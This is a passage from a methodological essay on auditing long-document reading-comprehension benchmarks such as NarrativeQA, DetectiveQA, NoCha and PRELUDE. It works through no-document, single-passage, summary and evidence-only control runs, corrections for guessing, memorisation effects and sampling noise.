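The question writers also took their vocabulary from the summaries, whose wording differs from that of the full texts. A span model can only copy its answer from the text it is given. The extract from *Ghostbusters II* doesn't contain the word "son", so the model couldn't have answered "her son" even when given the right scene. Kočiský and colleagues suspected that differences in words and grammar hurt the span model especially badly.

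The third row of the table helps to isolate this effect. Software was given the reference answer and searched the entire text for the run of words that best matched it. This removed any difficulty in finding the right place or working out the answer, but the score still fell by 10 points. Most of that drop must come from answers that the story doesn't express in the same words. Some could still come from scattered evidence, because an answer that sums up several chapters won't appear as a phrase in any of them. The 10 points probably understate the difference in wording, because chance matches are more likely in the longer text.

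In 2021, Mou, Yang and colleagues separated the causes a little further in *Narrative Question Answering with Cutting-Edge Open-Domain QA Techniques*. They raised the test score on full stories to 29.21 by using the newer language model BART and a better method of selecting passages. The same model scored 16.83 with no text. When they let the search software use the reference answer as well as the question, the score rose to 39.32. A BART model given the summaries scored 66.9.

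So better searching accounted for about 10 points, leaving a gap of more than 27. We can't attribute that gap to distance either. Even with the answer in the query, the software was still only matching words, and the exact answer appeared in its top five passages for only 36% of the validation questions. The gap comes from a mix of failed searches, answers worded differently from the text, inferences like the one about Oscar, scattered evidence and, to a small extent, wrongly paired books. A benchmark in which every question depended on a single paragraph could produce the same pattern of scores.

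### What question types leave out

Mou and colleagues also had five annotators sort 1,000 NarrativeQA questions by what they ask about. Two people labelled a subset of 150, and their labels agreed 88% of the time. About 75% of the questions concern events. Around 34% ask about part of a single event, such as who did something or where, and 41% ask how events are related. The relations are cause (12.6% of all questions), order in time (12.6%) and one event forming part of another (15.4%).

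These figures are sometimes useful as evidence that NarrativeQA tests more than looking up names and places. Mou and colleagues' best system also scored lower on questions about causes (22.86) than on those about relations between people or things (40.48), so the event questions seem to have been harder for it. Since a relation between events involves at least two events, one might take the 41% as a rough estimate of the share of questions that need separate passages.

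A question's type would be a poor estimate of the distance between the passages needed to answer it. Suppose the dinner scene in the ferry-house novel says that Judge Rehn took off his gloves because he had spilled wine on them. That one sentence would answer "Why did the judge take off his gloves?", even though the question is about causes. "Who left Clara at the ferry house?" asks only for a participant in a single event, but answering it takes passages 71,000 words apart.

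The labelling procedure could not have picked up this difference, because the annotators worked from the question and answer and did not look for the passages in the book. They were also instructed that when a question fitted both an event type and a relation type, they should choose the relation if answering required understanding it. This rule is sensible for studying comprehension, but it makes the 41% somewhat larger than a stricter definition would.

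### Counting evidence automatically

Because tracing by hand is slow, it would help if software could do it. The most detailed attempt so far is by Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongForge*. They wanted to know how much of a document the answers in training data actually use, and built an analyzer that works backwards from each answer:

1. A program cuts the document into chunks of up to 1,200 characters and numbers the sentences. It also splits the answer into sentences.
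2. A language model breaks the question into the separate pieces of information it asks for, without seeing the answer.
3. The model examines every chunk and returns the numbers of any sentences that support part of the answer or respond to part of the question. The program then copies those sentences from the document, so the model can't invent evidence.
4. The model links the evidence to the sentences of the answer, step by step, and discards evidence that is redundant.
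5. The program counts the distinct pieces of evidence that remain. It also records how many chunks lie between the first and the last.

Chen and colleagues examine every chunk because a search would miss some of the evidence. This takes about 100 calls to the model per question on average.

In the analyzer's results for 6,834 questions from seven training datasets, the median answer used 5 pieces of evidence, and on average only 12.1% of a document's chunks supplied any. A document ten times as long came with only about 40% more evidence. These are training data, so the figures may differ for benchmarks.

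Two auditors with experience of such data checked 346 of the questions piece by piece. The stricter auditor judged the evidence count usable in 99.7% of cases. A usable count could still be off by one or two, which is a lot when the median is 5, but the result suggests that the analyzer seldom gets the amount of evidence badly wrong.

The analyzer's main limitation for tracing benchmark questions is that it measures which passages a written answer uses, and the question may need fewer. An answer that mentions both the scene in chapter 2 and the dinner in chapter 30 will count as using both, even if the paragraph in chapter 38 would have been enough. Discarding redundant evidence helps somewhat, but the analyzer doesn't search for the smallest sufficient set of passages or test whether the answer still holds without a given passage, so someone still has to do steps 3 and 4 of the tracing procedure.

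Benchmark answers are also much shorter than the answers in training data, which could make the analyzer miss evidence. NarrativeQA's answers average under five tokens. If the answer is just "Judge Rehn", a model that reads the dinner scene in isolation will find a man taking off his gloves, but will have nothing to connect his missing fingers with an infant at a ferry house. If it also has the list of facts from step 1, it can look for a man without those two fingers.

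## Testing a benchmark by giving the model less text

Tracing evidence is slow, even with software. It's quicker to rerun the benchmark with less text and compare the scores. Such a run is a *control condition*, which uses the same questions but withholds or replaces part or all of the source.

If a model scores as well without the text as with it, it didn't need the text to answer. A lower score is harder to interpret, because removing or changing text can hurt performance in ways unrelated to long-range reasoning.

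### The first controls

The method is older than most long-document benchmarks. *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) measured how well models did on five popular reading tests without the passage or without the question. Models at that time learned each test from its own training questions, so Kaushik and Lipton altered the data before training. To remove the question, they paired each passage and its answer with a random question. To remove the passage, they replaced it with random text, which still contained the candidate answers if the model had to choose among them.

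The table shows results for four of the tests, as percentages (F1 for SQuAD, accuracy for the others):

| | Question and passage | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, missing nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

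In the Children's Book Test, the passage is 20 consecutive sentences from a children's book, and the question is the next sentence with one word missing. There are ten options, so guessing would score 10%. When the missing word was a name, a model that saw only the incomplete sentence was right half the time. The CNN test was harder to answer without the passage, perhaps because its makers had replaced all names with placeholders, which stopped models from using what they knew about particular people.

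Kaushik and Lipton also tried giving a model only the last of the 20 sentences. It scored 22.8% at filling in missing names, compared with 22.6% when given the whole passage. They took this as a sign that the passages require less reading than their length suggests. But a better model scored 74.9% on the same task with the whole passage, so the first model may have failed to use the other 19 sentences.

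The next year, two groups tested datasets whose questions were supposed to require several passages. One of the datasets was HotpotQA, whose writers based each question on two Wikipedia paragraphs. The model gets those two paragraphs mixed with eight others.

In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) built a model that scored each sentence separately, so it couldn't combine information from different sentences. It picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA's questions, compared with 5.4% for a random pick. This was easier than answering the questions, since the model didn't have to produce the answer itself. They also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by adding nine randomly chosen names to each right answer. A model given only the question and the options scored 68.0%, while two models also given the text scored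 70.0% and 68.8%, so the text helped very little.

In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) had BERT read each paragraph separately and took the answer from the paragraph that seemed most likely to contain one. This method scored 67.1 F1, compared with 69.8 for the best published system at the time. They then tested graduate students on 200 questions whose two supposedly necessary paragraphs share a linking person or thing. The students scored 87.4 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 with one of those two missing.

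To find out why, Min and colleagues went through 100 such questions by hand:

- 27 did require both paragraphs.
- 35 had only one plausible answer among the ten paragraphs. One asks what government post was held by the actress who played a certain film role. Only one paragraph describes an actress with a government post, so the reader can ignore the film.
- 26 contained a redundant condition, so part of the question was enough.
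- 8 had never needed two paragraphs.
- 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers.

The 35 questions show that the surrounding text can matter as much as the question. A model choosing among all the actresses on Wikipedia would need the film role to pick out the right one. Some questions were also sound, though this wasn't visible in the average score. The single-paragraph model did about as well as chance on comparisons that need both paragraphs, such as which of two writers was born first.

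### Keeping the runs comparable

A gap between two runs is informative only if nothing but the text has changed. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, gives a good template. Xia ran five models with no text, retrieved passages, annotated evidence and the full text, and kept the questions, instructions, generation settings and scoring the same. In practice, this means four things:

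- Use the same model on the same questions. *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026) reports that its retrieval system scored between the open and commercial models that read whole novels, but warns that this is not a head-to-head result, because the books and the answering model were different.
- Change only the text in the prompt. If one run includes the novel's title, all of them should. *SagaScale* gives the title in its no-document run, which makes it a tougher test of memory than a question that doesn't name the book.
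- Match the amount of text when testing what kind of text helps. If a 5,000-token summary does better than a 100,000-token novel, the reason may just be that it's shorter.
- Compare the runs question by question. Two runs can both score 60% and get different questions right.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that length matters. The study put up to 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text between short exam problems and their questions. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the problem word for word in 970 of 1,000 cases, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Scores often fell even when the filler was blank space. The effect varied a lot. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics but only 1 point on a multi-subject exam. Newer models may lose less, so it's worth measuring the effect again for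 the model under test.

### The six runs

Start with no document, because a question that the model can answer from memory will look answerable in every later run.

| Text the model gets | What a high score shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model can answer without reading | Whether it remembers the source or the question gives the answer away |
| The single most useful passage | One place in the source is enough | Whether the model could have found that place |
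| Passages retrieved with the question | A search can stand in for reading the source | Whether the evidence was in one place or several |
| Summaries | The questions stay within what summaries retain | How far apart the evidence lies in the source |
| The annotated evidence | The questions are answerable, and the model can do the reasoning once it has the evidence | Whether all of that evidence is necessary |
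| The full source | The model can do the task as set | How it reached its answers |

Results from the **no-document control** differ widely between benchmarks. In *CL-bench* (2026), experts wrote texts containing new or obscure knowledge, and a model without the texts solved under 1% of the tasks. On single-document questions in *MGAL* (2026), average accuracy was 73% with the document and 31% without it. Without the document, models could answer questions about well-known facts, such as the 2030 date for global malaria targets, but could not say how many obstacles a particular document mentions. The paper concludes that performance comes largely from the text, which the averages support, although 31% is high for models that have not seen the document.

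Current models usually take this test without special training, whereas Kaushik and Lipton trained theirs on the incomplete data. Testing a model without training shows what it remembers and can guess from the wording. A trained model can also learn the question writers' habits, as BERT did when it learned to spot NarrativeXL's invented scenes from the options alone. A benchmark that comes with training questions should therefore be tested both ways.

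The **one-passage control** should use the best passage available, even if finding it requires knowing the answer, because a bad choice will make a local question look as if it needs more text. Yu and colleagues, for instance, searched with both the question and the answer, then had GPT-4o choose the best of 20 passages. It's better to choose one passage first and score one answer than to try every passage and count the question as local if any of them works. On a multiple-choice test, someone guessing among four options on 20 separate tries has a 99.7% chance of being right at least once.

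Testing with **retrieved passages** is closer to ordinary use, so the search should be given only the question. The test should also be run with several amounts of text, as in Xia's tests with 3, 8 and 16 passages. *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* found that a search guided by chapter summaries had a small advantage on questions that count events across a novel or interpret a symbol, while a plain similarity search did better on questions about a single fact. The mix of question types in a benchmark can therefore affect which search method looks better.

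The **summary control** replaces the original text with summaries, such as a published synopsis or a model's summaries of each chapter. Whoever writes them shouldn't see the questions, because the summaries would then tend to include the answers. The fair comparison is with original passages of the same total length, as Yu and colleagues did. A model can also score higher with a summary than with the full source, as o4-mini did with SciTrek's tables, because someone has already done part of the work.

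An **evidence-only run** tests the benchmark as well as the model. In *Narrative World Model* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered all 176 multi-step questions when given only the chapters containing the evidence. It did far worse when given all the chapters up to that point in the story, about 80,000 tokens, so the questions were sound and the extra text caused the difficulty.

That still doesn't show that the distance between pieces of evidence caused it. In one of Xia's synthetic tests, the evidence sat around a single chosen point in the text. Qwen2.5-14B nearly matched its evidence-only score with 4,000 tokens of text, but gained only about 16% of the possible improvement with 32,000.

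Xia calculates that share as

*R* = (*S*<sub>run</sub> − *S*<sub>none</sub>) / (*S*<sub>evidence</sub> − *S*<sub>none</sub>),

where *S*<sub>run</sub> is the score in the run of interest, *S*<sub>none</sub> is the score with no document and *S*<sub>evidence</sub> is the score with only the evidence. On 200 HotpotQA questions, Qwen2.5-14B's F1 was 0.241 with no document, 0.590 with three retrieved passages, 0.733 with the full text and 0.767 with the evidence. The full text therefore gave it (0.733 − 0.241) / (0.767 − 0.241) = 0.94 of the possible improvement, and retrieval gave it 0.66. (Xia's own figures are 0.91 and 0.64, because they average over groups of similar questions.)

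The ratio has no useful meaning if the evidence doesn't improve on the no-document score, which happened in 9 of the 38 groups. It can also exceed 1, because the marked evidence isn't always the best possible text. In *DetectiveQA*, a benchmark of questions about detective novels, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2024) found that models got some questions right with the full text but wrong with only the evidence. They suggest that removing most of a story can make the rest harder to understand.

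The **full-source run** should come last, and it is useless as a baseline if the model can't handle the length. On DetectiveQA, Llama-3.1-8B scored 39.4% without the novel and 28.2% with it. Xu and colleagues found that it picked up almost no clues once a text passed 100,000 tokens. Subtracting the first score from the second would give a negative benefit from reading, from which we could learn something about Llama but very little about the questions.

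### Solvable with a short text, unsolvable with none

LongBioBench requires two of these controls. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, built it from invented biographies, each giving six facts about a person, such as a birth date or a hobby. The software can add biographies to make the text longer without changing the question. A simple task is to name one person's hobby, and harder ones are to rank people by age or follow links between biographies.

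The first requirement is that models can do a task with a short text. Otherwise, a failure on a long text might come from the task itself. At 2,000 tokens, almost all the models had near-perfect scores on every task except finding two people with a given age difference, which was difficult by design. The second requirement is that models can't do the task without the text. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both failed the simple task when they got only the questions.

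If a task meets both requirements, a change in score can't be explained by the reasoning being too hard at any length or by the model already knowing the answers. The task still may not need long-range reasoning, since the simple task meets both requirements and its answer is in one sentence.

The no-document check also covered only that simple task. As Yang and colleagues point out, guessing is right 50% of the time in the ranking task with two people. That task therefore can't meet the second requirement without a correction for chance.

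They also found that their best model did better when they put the relevant biographies among unrelated essays instead of other biographies, by 7.9% on the simple task, 28.3% on a harder one and 88.9% on the hardest. Unrelated filler makes the evidence stand out, so an evidence-only run padded with essays may be as long as a novel and still be much easier to search.

### Correcting for guesses

A recent test on long novels shows how much of a multiple-choice score can remain when the text is gone. Fu (2026), in *Beyond Linear Context*, took 234 four-option questions about 30 detective novels from DetectiveQA. One small model, with 9 billion parameters, answered them all under nine conditions. The main results were:

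| What the model got | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 94 | 40.17% |
| Last 50,000 characters of the novel | 108 | 46.15% |
| Compressed version of the whole book | 120 | 51.28% |
| Retrieved passages | 121 | 51.71% |
| Passages chosen with a map of people and events | 126 | 53.85% |

A model that had read nothing scored 40.17%, less than 14 points below the best system. Guessing alone would get a quarter of the questions right, so this score doesn't mean that the model knew the answers to 40% of them.

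Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *K* of the questions and guesses evenly among *m* options on the rest. Its score is

*s* = *K* + (1 − *K*) / *m*,

which gives

*K* = (*s* − 1/*m*) / (1 − 1/*m*).

With four options and a score of 40%, *K* is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20. So the model knew about 20% of the answers, or 47 of the 234, and probably guessed another 47 correctly. The same correction lowers the best system's score from 53.85% to about 38%, so reading added about 18 points.

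These figures are rough because there are only 234 questions. Fu gives a 95% interval of 34.1% to 46.6% for the no-document score, which puts *K* between 12% and 29%.

The correction also assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly, but often it can rule out some of the options. If it could eliminate two of the four options on 60% of the questions and none on the rest, it would score 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.40 without knowing any of the answers. *K* is therefore best read as the model's advantage over blind guessing when it doesn't have the text.

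The improvement from reading is probably real. The best system got 60 questions right that the no-document run got wrong, and missed 28 that the no-document run got right, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. But Fu can't say which way of choosing text works best, because none of the 15 comparisons between the map-based methods and the other ways of supplying text was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons.

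Xu and colleagues cut each novel off before the answer appears, but Fu's maps cover the complete novel, including many of the paragraphs that reveal the answer. Some of the correct answers may therefore come from finding the detective's explanation instead of connecting the clues.

### Mistakes in reading the results

Counting refusals as errors penalizes models that decline to guess. On four-option questions, a model that knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 40%. A model that knows just as much but declines to guess will score 20%, and the correction for guessing will then estimate its knowledge as less than zero.

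In the DetectiveQA tests, Claude 3 Opus had the highest score with the novels, 81.95%, and the lowest without them, 23.43%, which is just below chance. The other nine models scored between about 34% and 45% without the novels. Refusals may explain the difference, although Xu and colleagues don't report them. The scoring instructions in *GACC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models compress documents, count a non-answer as incorrect. That's reasonable for a test of performance, but in a no-document control it can make a model that declines to guess look as if it remembers nothing. The prompt should tell the model to give its best guess, and the results should list refusals and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.

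**A summary may prompt recall of the full text.** A synopsis of a famous novel names the characters and places, which may help a model recall details that the synopsis leaves out. GPT-4o did something similar with LaRA's novels when given only titles and lists of names. A high score in the summary control might therefore come from memory, even if the no-document score was low.

One check is to delete from the summary the sentences that support the answer. If the model still answers correctly more often than it did with no document, the remaining text is helping it remember or guess. Another check is to change the facts. *MemoReason* (2026) compared real documents with fictitious versions. On questions whose answer had to be copied from the text, all nine models did worse with the fictitious versions, six of them significantly. Models may also be more likely to answer from memory when a real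 document lacks the evidence, but this result wasn't statistically significant. These findings make the problem well worth checking for, but they don't show that it explains every high summary score.

**Mistaking weak retrieval for distant evidence**  
A poor retrieval result may only mean that the search missed the evidence, as with NarrativeQA's first scores. Min and colleagues measured this effect when they tested their single-paragraph model on all of Wikipedia. Its F1 was 38.4 with 10 retrieved paragraphs and 39.1 with 500. Adding the two paragraphs that each question came from raised the score to 53.1. The model still read one paragraph at a time, so the 14-point gain came entirely from paragraphs the search had missed.

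The same thing would happen with the question of who left Clara at the ferry house. A search for her name and the ferry house will find chapter 2, but it will probably miss the dinner scene, which mentions neither. It would also miss that scene if the dinner were in chapter 3. Stronger searches help separate the explanations. Xia found that stronger searches narrowed some of the gaps between retrieval and the full text but didn't reverse them. To measure distance itself, researchers can mark where the evidence is. *Reading Between the Chapters* (2026) does this for a set of questions about books by listing the sections that each question requires. The first and last required sections are typically 9 sections apart, about half the length of the book.

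Fu separated out the 140 questions that the model got wrong without the novel and described them as the ones no model can answer without it. The best system got 60 of them (42.86%) right. But this grouping is based on a single run of one model, and about half of the 94 questions that model got right without the novel were probably lucky guesses.

The other results fit this estimate well. If 47 of the 94 were known and the best system answered the other 47, the lucky guesses, at the same 42.86% rate, it should have got about 67 of the 94 right, and it got 66. Throwing out all 94 as answerable from memory would therefore remove around 47 questions that need the book.

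The order of the options can also affect whether the model answers correctly. When Fu gave the model all the annotated clues, it was correct on 79% of the questions whose answer was option D, but on only 22% to 53% when the answer was another option. Labeling a question therefore requires several runs, with the options shuffled each time. A model guessing at random among four options has a 1.6% chance of being right three times in a row.

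**Running the control on an older or weaker model.** Yang and colleagues evaluated 18 models, including GPT-4o, but ran the no-document check on only two small ones. This did little harm because their benchmark is about invented people, whom no model could have read about. With published novels it would be a serious mistake, because a newer or larger model may remember a book that the control model was never trained on, and its higher score would look like better reading. Fu's 40.17% is the no-document score of one 9-billion-parameter model, so anyone who tests a larger model on the same novels has to run the control again.

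## A worked audit of five story benchmarks

In an appendix to the PRELUDE paper, Yu and colleagues ran several of these controls on five story benchmarks, their own and four existing ones. They had a stake in the result, because they wanted to show that PRELUDE avoids weaknesses the others have. But they published the scores behind each measure, so anyone can redo the arithmetic.

NarrativeQA, DetectiveQA and PRELUDE are mentioned above. The other two benchmarks are the multiple-choice part of InfiniteBench, which replaces key names in published novels, and the public part of NoCha, in which a model judges whether claims about four classic novels are true.

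Yu and colleagues took about 100 questions from each benchmark. The InfiniteBench questions covered 25 books, and the DetectiveQA and NarrativeQA questions covered 10 each. For NoCha, they probably used all 126 public claims, since most of the audit's NoCha scores correspond to whole numbers of claims out of 126. The count of public claims comes from *PonsRAG* (2026), a paper on retrieval from long narratives.

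GPT-4o answered the questions in all the runs below:

| | InfiniteBench | DetectiveQA | NarrativeQA | NoCha (public) | PRELUDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 7.1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| People | 100.0 | 94.0 | 64.3 | 97.0 | 82.0 |
| No document | 77.0 | 50.5 | 36.1 | 80.2 | 56.0 |
| Best single passage | 84.0 | 55.2 | 32.9 | 57.4 | 53.0 |
| 20 passages | 85.0 | 73.3 | 35.9 | 73.8 | 59.0 |
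| Original passages, up to 10,000 tokens | 83.0 | 77.4 | 23.9 | 68.3 | 61.0 |
| Summaries of passages, up to 10,000 tokens | 80.1 | 77.2 | 27.1 | 73.8 | 59.0 |

The human scores vary in quality. InfiniteBench's 100 is an assumption, because its makers said only that people can do the task almost perfectly. NoCha's 97 matches a check in *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024), where new readers labeled 152 claims from six books and agreed with the original labels on 148. For PRELUDE, three people who hadn't worked on the labels answered 100 items.

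### Room left beyond memory

The first measure is how much of the distance between guessing and human performance remains when the model has no book:

room left = (human − no document) / (human − random).

For NarrativeQA, this ratio is (64.3 − 36.1) / (64.3 − 7.1) = 28.2 / 57.2, or 49.3%. For PRELUDE it is 26 / 32, or 81%. It is 63% for DetectiveQA, 36% for NoCha and 31% for InfiniteBench.

So GPT-4o covered about half the distance on NarrativeQA, and about two-thirds on NoCha and InfiniteBench, without reading anything. It most likely relied on what it remembered of the books or of writing about them. Karpinska and colleagues say that NoCha's four classics were most likely in the models' training data. They also found that swapping names in InfiniteBench's novels gave little protection, since GPT-4 Turbo could recognize the original novels from excerpts and identify the changed names.

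PRELUDE's no-document score of 56 is almost no evidence of memory. Of the benchmark's 795 items, 434 are labeled "consistent", so a model that always gave that answer would score 55% on the full set.

But a benchmark can leave a lot of room that reading doesn't fill. On DetectiveQA, GPT-4o's best score with text was 26.9 points above its score without, which filled well over half of the room. On InfiniteBench, text filled 8 of 23 points, and on PRELUDE only 5 of 26. PRELUDE has so much room left partly because GPT-4o did badly on it with or without passages from the book. The 81% is a good reason to think GPT-4o couldn't answer from memory, but it is weak evidence about whether the answers depend on distant passages.

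NarrativeQA has the oddest pair of scores. GPT-4o got 36.1 with no book and 35.9 with 20 passages, even though the software had used the reference answer to find those passages. One explanation is that GPT-4o already knew the plots, so the passages told it nothing new. This is probably part of it, but memory can't be the whole explanation, for two reasons:

- QwQ-32B, a model trained for reasoning, scored 42.3 from 20 passages found in the same way. The passages evidently contained information that GPT-4o didn't turn into correct answers.
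- With up to 10,000 tokens of original passages, GPT-4o scored 23.9, which is 12 points *worse* than with no text. If the passages had merely been redundant, the score should have stayed about the same.

Yu and colleagues don't explain this drop. The passages may have led GPT-4o to answer from the wrong scene. They may also have changed how it worded its answers. That would matter if the scoring counted words shared with the reference answers, but Yu and colleagues don't name the metric for NarrativeQA in the appendix.

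### One passage or twenty

For the second measure, Yu and colleagues compared the 20 passages with the best one among them, as GPT-4o judged it:

gain beyond one passage = (20 passages − best one) / (20 passages − random).

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| InfiniteBench | 1.0 / 60.0 | 1.7% |
| NarrativeQA | 3.0 / 28.8 | 10% |
| DetectiveQA | 18.1 / 48.3 | 37% |
| PRELUDE | 6.0 / 9.0 | 67% |
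| NoCha | 16.4 / 23.8 | 69% |

Yu and colleagues interpret a low figure as a sign that the benchmark mainly tests retrieval, since a model that finds the right passage needs little else. A high figure would mean that the questions depend on several parts of the book. On this interpretation, a single passage can stand in for the full book in InfiniteBench and NarrativeQA, but not in most of NoCha or PRELUDE.

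The trouble is that the formula counts from random guessing, although the model also has its memory. On InfiniteBench, GPT-4o scored 84 with one passage, but it scored 77 with none. The passage added only 7 points, and the formula gives it credit for 59. Replacing the random score with the no-document score makes a large difference:

- InfiniteBench rises from 1.7% to 1 / 8, or 12.5%.
- DetectiveQA rises from 37% to 18.1 / 22.8, or 79%.
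- PRELUDE becomes 6 / 3, or 200%.
- NarrativeQA and NoCha have no meaningful value, because 20 passages did no better than no document.

Of the five benchmarks, DetectiveQA now seems to depend most clearly on several passages. It is also the only one on which the text helped GPT-4o a lot.

PRELUDE's share came out at an impossible 200% because GPT-4o scored lower with the best single passage (53) than with no text (56). Adding a passage also lowered the score on NarrativeQA and, by much more, on NoCha, from 80.2 to 57.4. A relevant passage can't remove anything the model learned in training, so it must have changed how the model answered.

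One plausible reason, in a true-or-false test, is that the model treats a passage's silence about a true claim as evidence that the claim is false. Yu and colleagues saw something similar on PRELUDE. Models given retrieved passages answered "contradict" more often and objected to minor inconsistencies, even though their instructions were to "consider both the snippets and your knowledge about the book".

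If this is also what happened on NoCha, much of its 69% comes from the harm that a single passage did, and the other 19 passages partly undid it. Karpinska and colleagues' hand labels point the same way. They had annotators examine 121 pairs of claims from eight books:

- 12.4% needed only one or two sentences;
- 39.7% needed a longer continuous passage;
- 47.9% needed reasoning over the book as a whole.

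If the public novels are similar, a model that had the right passage for the first two groups and guessed on the rest would get about 76% of claims right. GPT-4o got 57.4%. So roughly half of NoCha's claims seem to need distant passages, rather than two-thirds.

Results on less familiar books also suggest that memory distorted the audit. NoCha's full set has 1,001 pairs, mostly about novels from 2023 and 2024. Karpinska and colleagues tested GPT-4o on these pairs, and it judged both claims correctly in 28.2% of them with 5 excerpts, 44.1% with 25 and 49.7% with 50. Guessing would score 25%. More text clearly helped, though some of the improvement may come from local questions, because a longer list of excerpts is more likely to include the right one.

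A low gain can also reflect a weak reader. If a model can't connect passages, giving it 20 won't help, even when the evidence is scattered. This might matter a lot on NarrativeQA, where QwQ-32B scored 42.3. If its score with one passage were the same as GPT-4o's, the benchmark's gain would be 9.4 / 35.2, or 27%, instead of 10%. Yu and colleagues didn't run QwQ-32B with one passage, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

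Other evidence also supports the view that most NarrativeQA questions need only a few passages of the book. *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the questions and answers to select supporting passages from 20 books. The books averaged 69.2 passages each, and the selection averaged 2.3 per question. A model scored 52.9 on F1 with the selected passages and 50.8 with the full books. The team overlaps with PRELUDE's, but the test is different. The results don't show how far apart the selected passages are.

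### Original text or summaries

In the third comparison, the model gets up to 10,000 tokens of original passages in one run and up to 10,000 tokens of passage summaries in the other. Yu and colleagues report the difference as a share of the summary score. Summaries did better on NarrativeQA, where the difference is (23.9 − 27.1) / 27.1, or −11.8%, and on NoCha, where it is (68.3 − 73.8) / 73.8, or −7.5%. Original text did slightly better on the other three, by 3.6% on InfiniteBench, 3.4% on PRELUDE and 0.3% on DetectiveQA.

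They conclude that where summaries do better, the questions are mainly about the important events that summaries keep. This fits NarrativeQA, whose question writers saw only summaries. It could also fit NoCha, since readers wrote its claims about novels they had finished.

But summaries also cover more of the book than the same length of original text. The NarrativeQA books in the sample average 104,000 tokens, so 10,000 tokens of original text is about a tenth of a book. If each summary were a tenth as long as its passage, 10,000 tokens of summaries would cover nearly all of it, and the software could choose badly and still supply something relevant. PRELUDE books average 408,000 tokens, so 10,000 tokens of summaries would cover only about a quarter of a book. This alone might explain why summaries helped less on PRELUDE.

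A tester could separate the effect of lost detail from the effect of coverage by adding a third run, which uses summaries of exactly the passages in the original-text run. Any drop in score from the original-text run to the third run would come from lost detail, and any difference in score between the two summary runs would come from coverage.

Li and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B a much shorter proxy, a single summary of each book. For NarrativeQA, these summaries were 240 to 1,243 tokens long, while each retrieved passage could be up to 1,200 tokens long.

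| | One summary | 3 passages | 10 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA (F1) | 39.2 | 41.1 | 49.1 |
| InfiniteBench | 72.1 | 75.6 | 86.9 |
| DetectiveQA, English | 61.3 | 55.5 | 71.2 |
| NoCha, public (both claims in a pair right) | 31.8 | 33.3 | 41.3 |

The summary did about as well as three passages on NarrativeQA and NoCha, and better on DetectiveQA. Ten passages did better than the summary on every benchmark. So a short summary is an efficient substitute for the full text on these benchmarks, but it leaves out details that some questions need. Without testing the model with no document, we can't tell how much of the summary score came from the model's memory of the stories.

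### How much could be noise

If a model has a true accuracy of *p*, the standard error of its score on *n* questions is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With 100 questions, the standard error is 5 points when accuracy is near 50% and 3.6 points when it is near 85%. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so a model that scores 59% could have a true accuracy of 50% or 68%.

Comparisons between two runs are usually more precise than this suggests, because both use the same questions. The precision depends on how many answers changed. PRELUDE's gain from one passage to 20 was 6 items in 100. If 6 answers improved and none got worse, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3% of the time. If 16 improved and 10 got worse, for the same net gain, it would do so about a third of the time. The published table gives only totals, so we can't tell which case is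 closer to the truth.

Dividing by a small number makes this worse. PRELUDE's 67% is 6 points out of 9, so it would have fallen to 33% if the score with one passage had been 56 instead of 53, and risen to 100% if that score had been 50. Each of these 3-point changes is smaller than one standard error.

Yu and colleagues' measure of reasoning depth has the same weakness. It takes the difference in score between QwQ-32B and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, both using 20 passages, and divides it by QwQ-32B's advantage over guessing. PRELUDE again gets 67%, the highest of the five, but this time from a difference of 4 points divided by an advantage of 6. DetectiveQA has a larger difference, 12.4 points, but gets only 22% because both models did much better than guessing, QwQ-32B by 56 points.

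The gaps between one passage and 20 on DetectiveQA (18 points) and NoCha (16 points) are too large for this kind of noise. The gaps on the other three benchmarks could be chance. So could the differences between original text and summaries on all five, including the apparent advantage of summaries on NoCha, which amounts to seven claims.

Other work on evaluation suggests similar limits. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) drew small samples from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam. Samples of 100 random questions could reliably detect differences between models only when they were about 4.4 points or larger. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluation results, reports that a 2-point gap is often within the noise even on a benchmark with a few thousand questions.

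The small number of books also adds uncertainty. Questions about the same novel aren't independent, because a model that remembers the novel will tend to get many of them right. On PRELUDE, GPT-4o's accuracy without the book ranged from 42.7% for *The Redeemer* to 70.9% for *In Search of the Castaways*, each with more than 80 items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for this grouping can more than triple the standard error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) adds that the usual methods for calculating error bars can fail with fewer than a few hundred questions.

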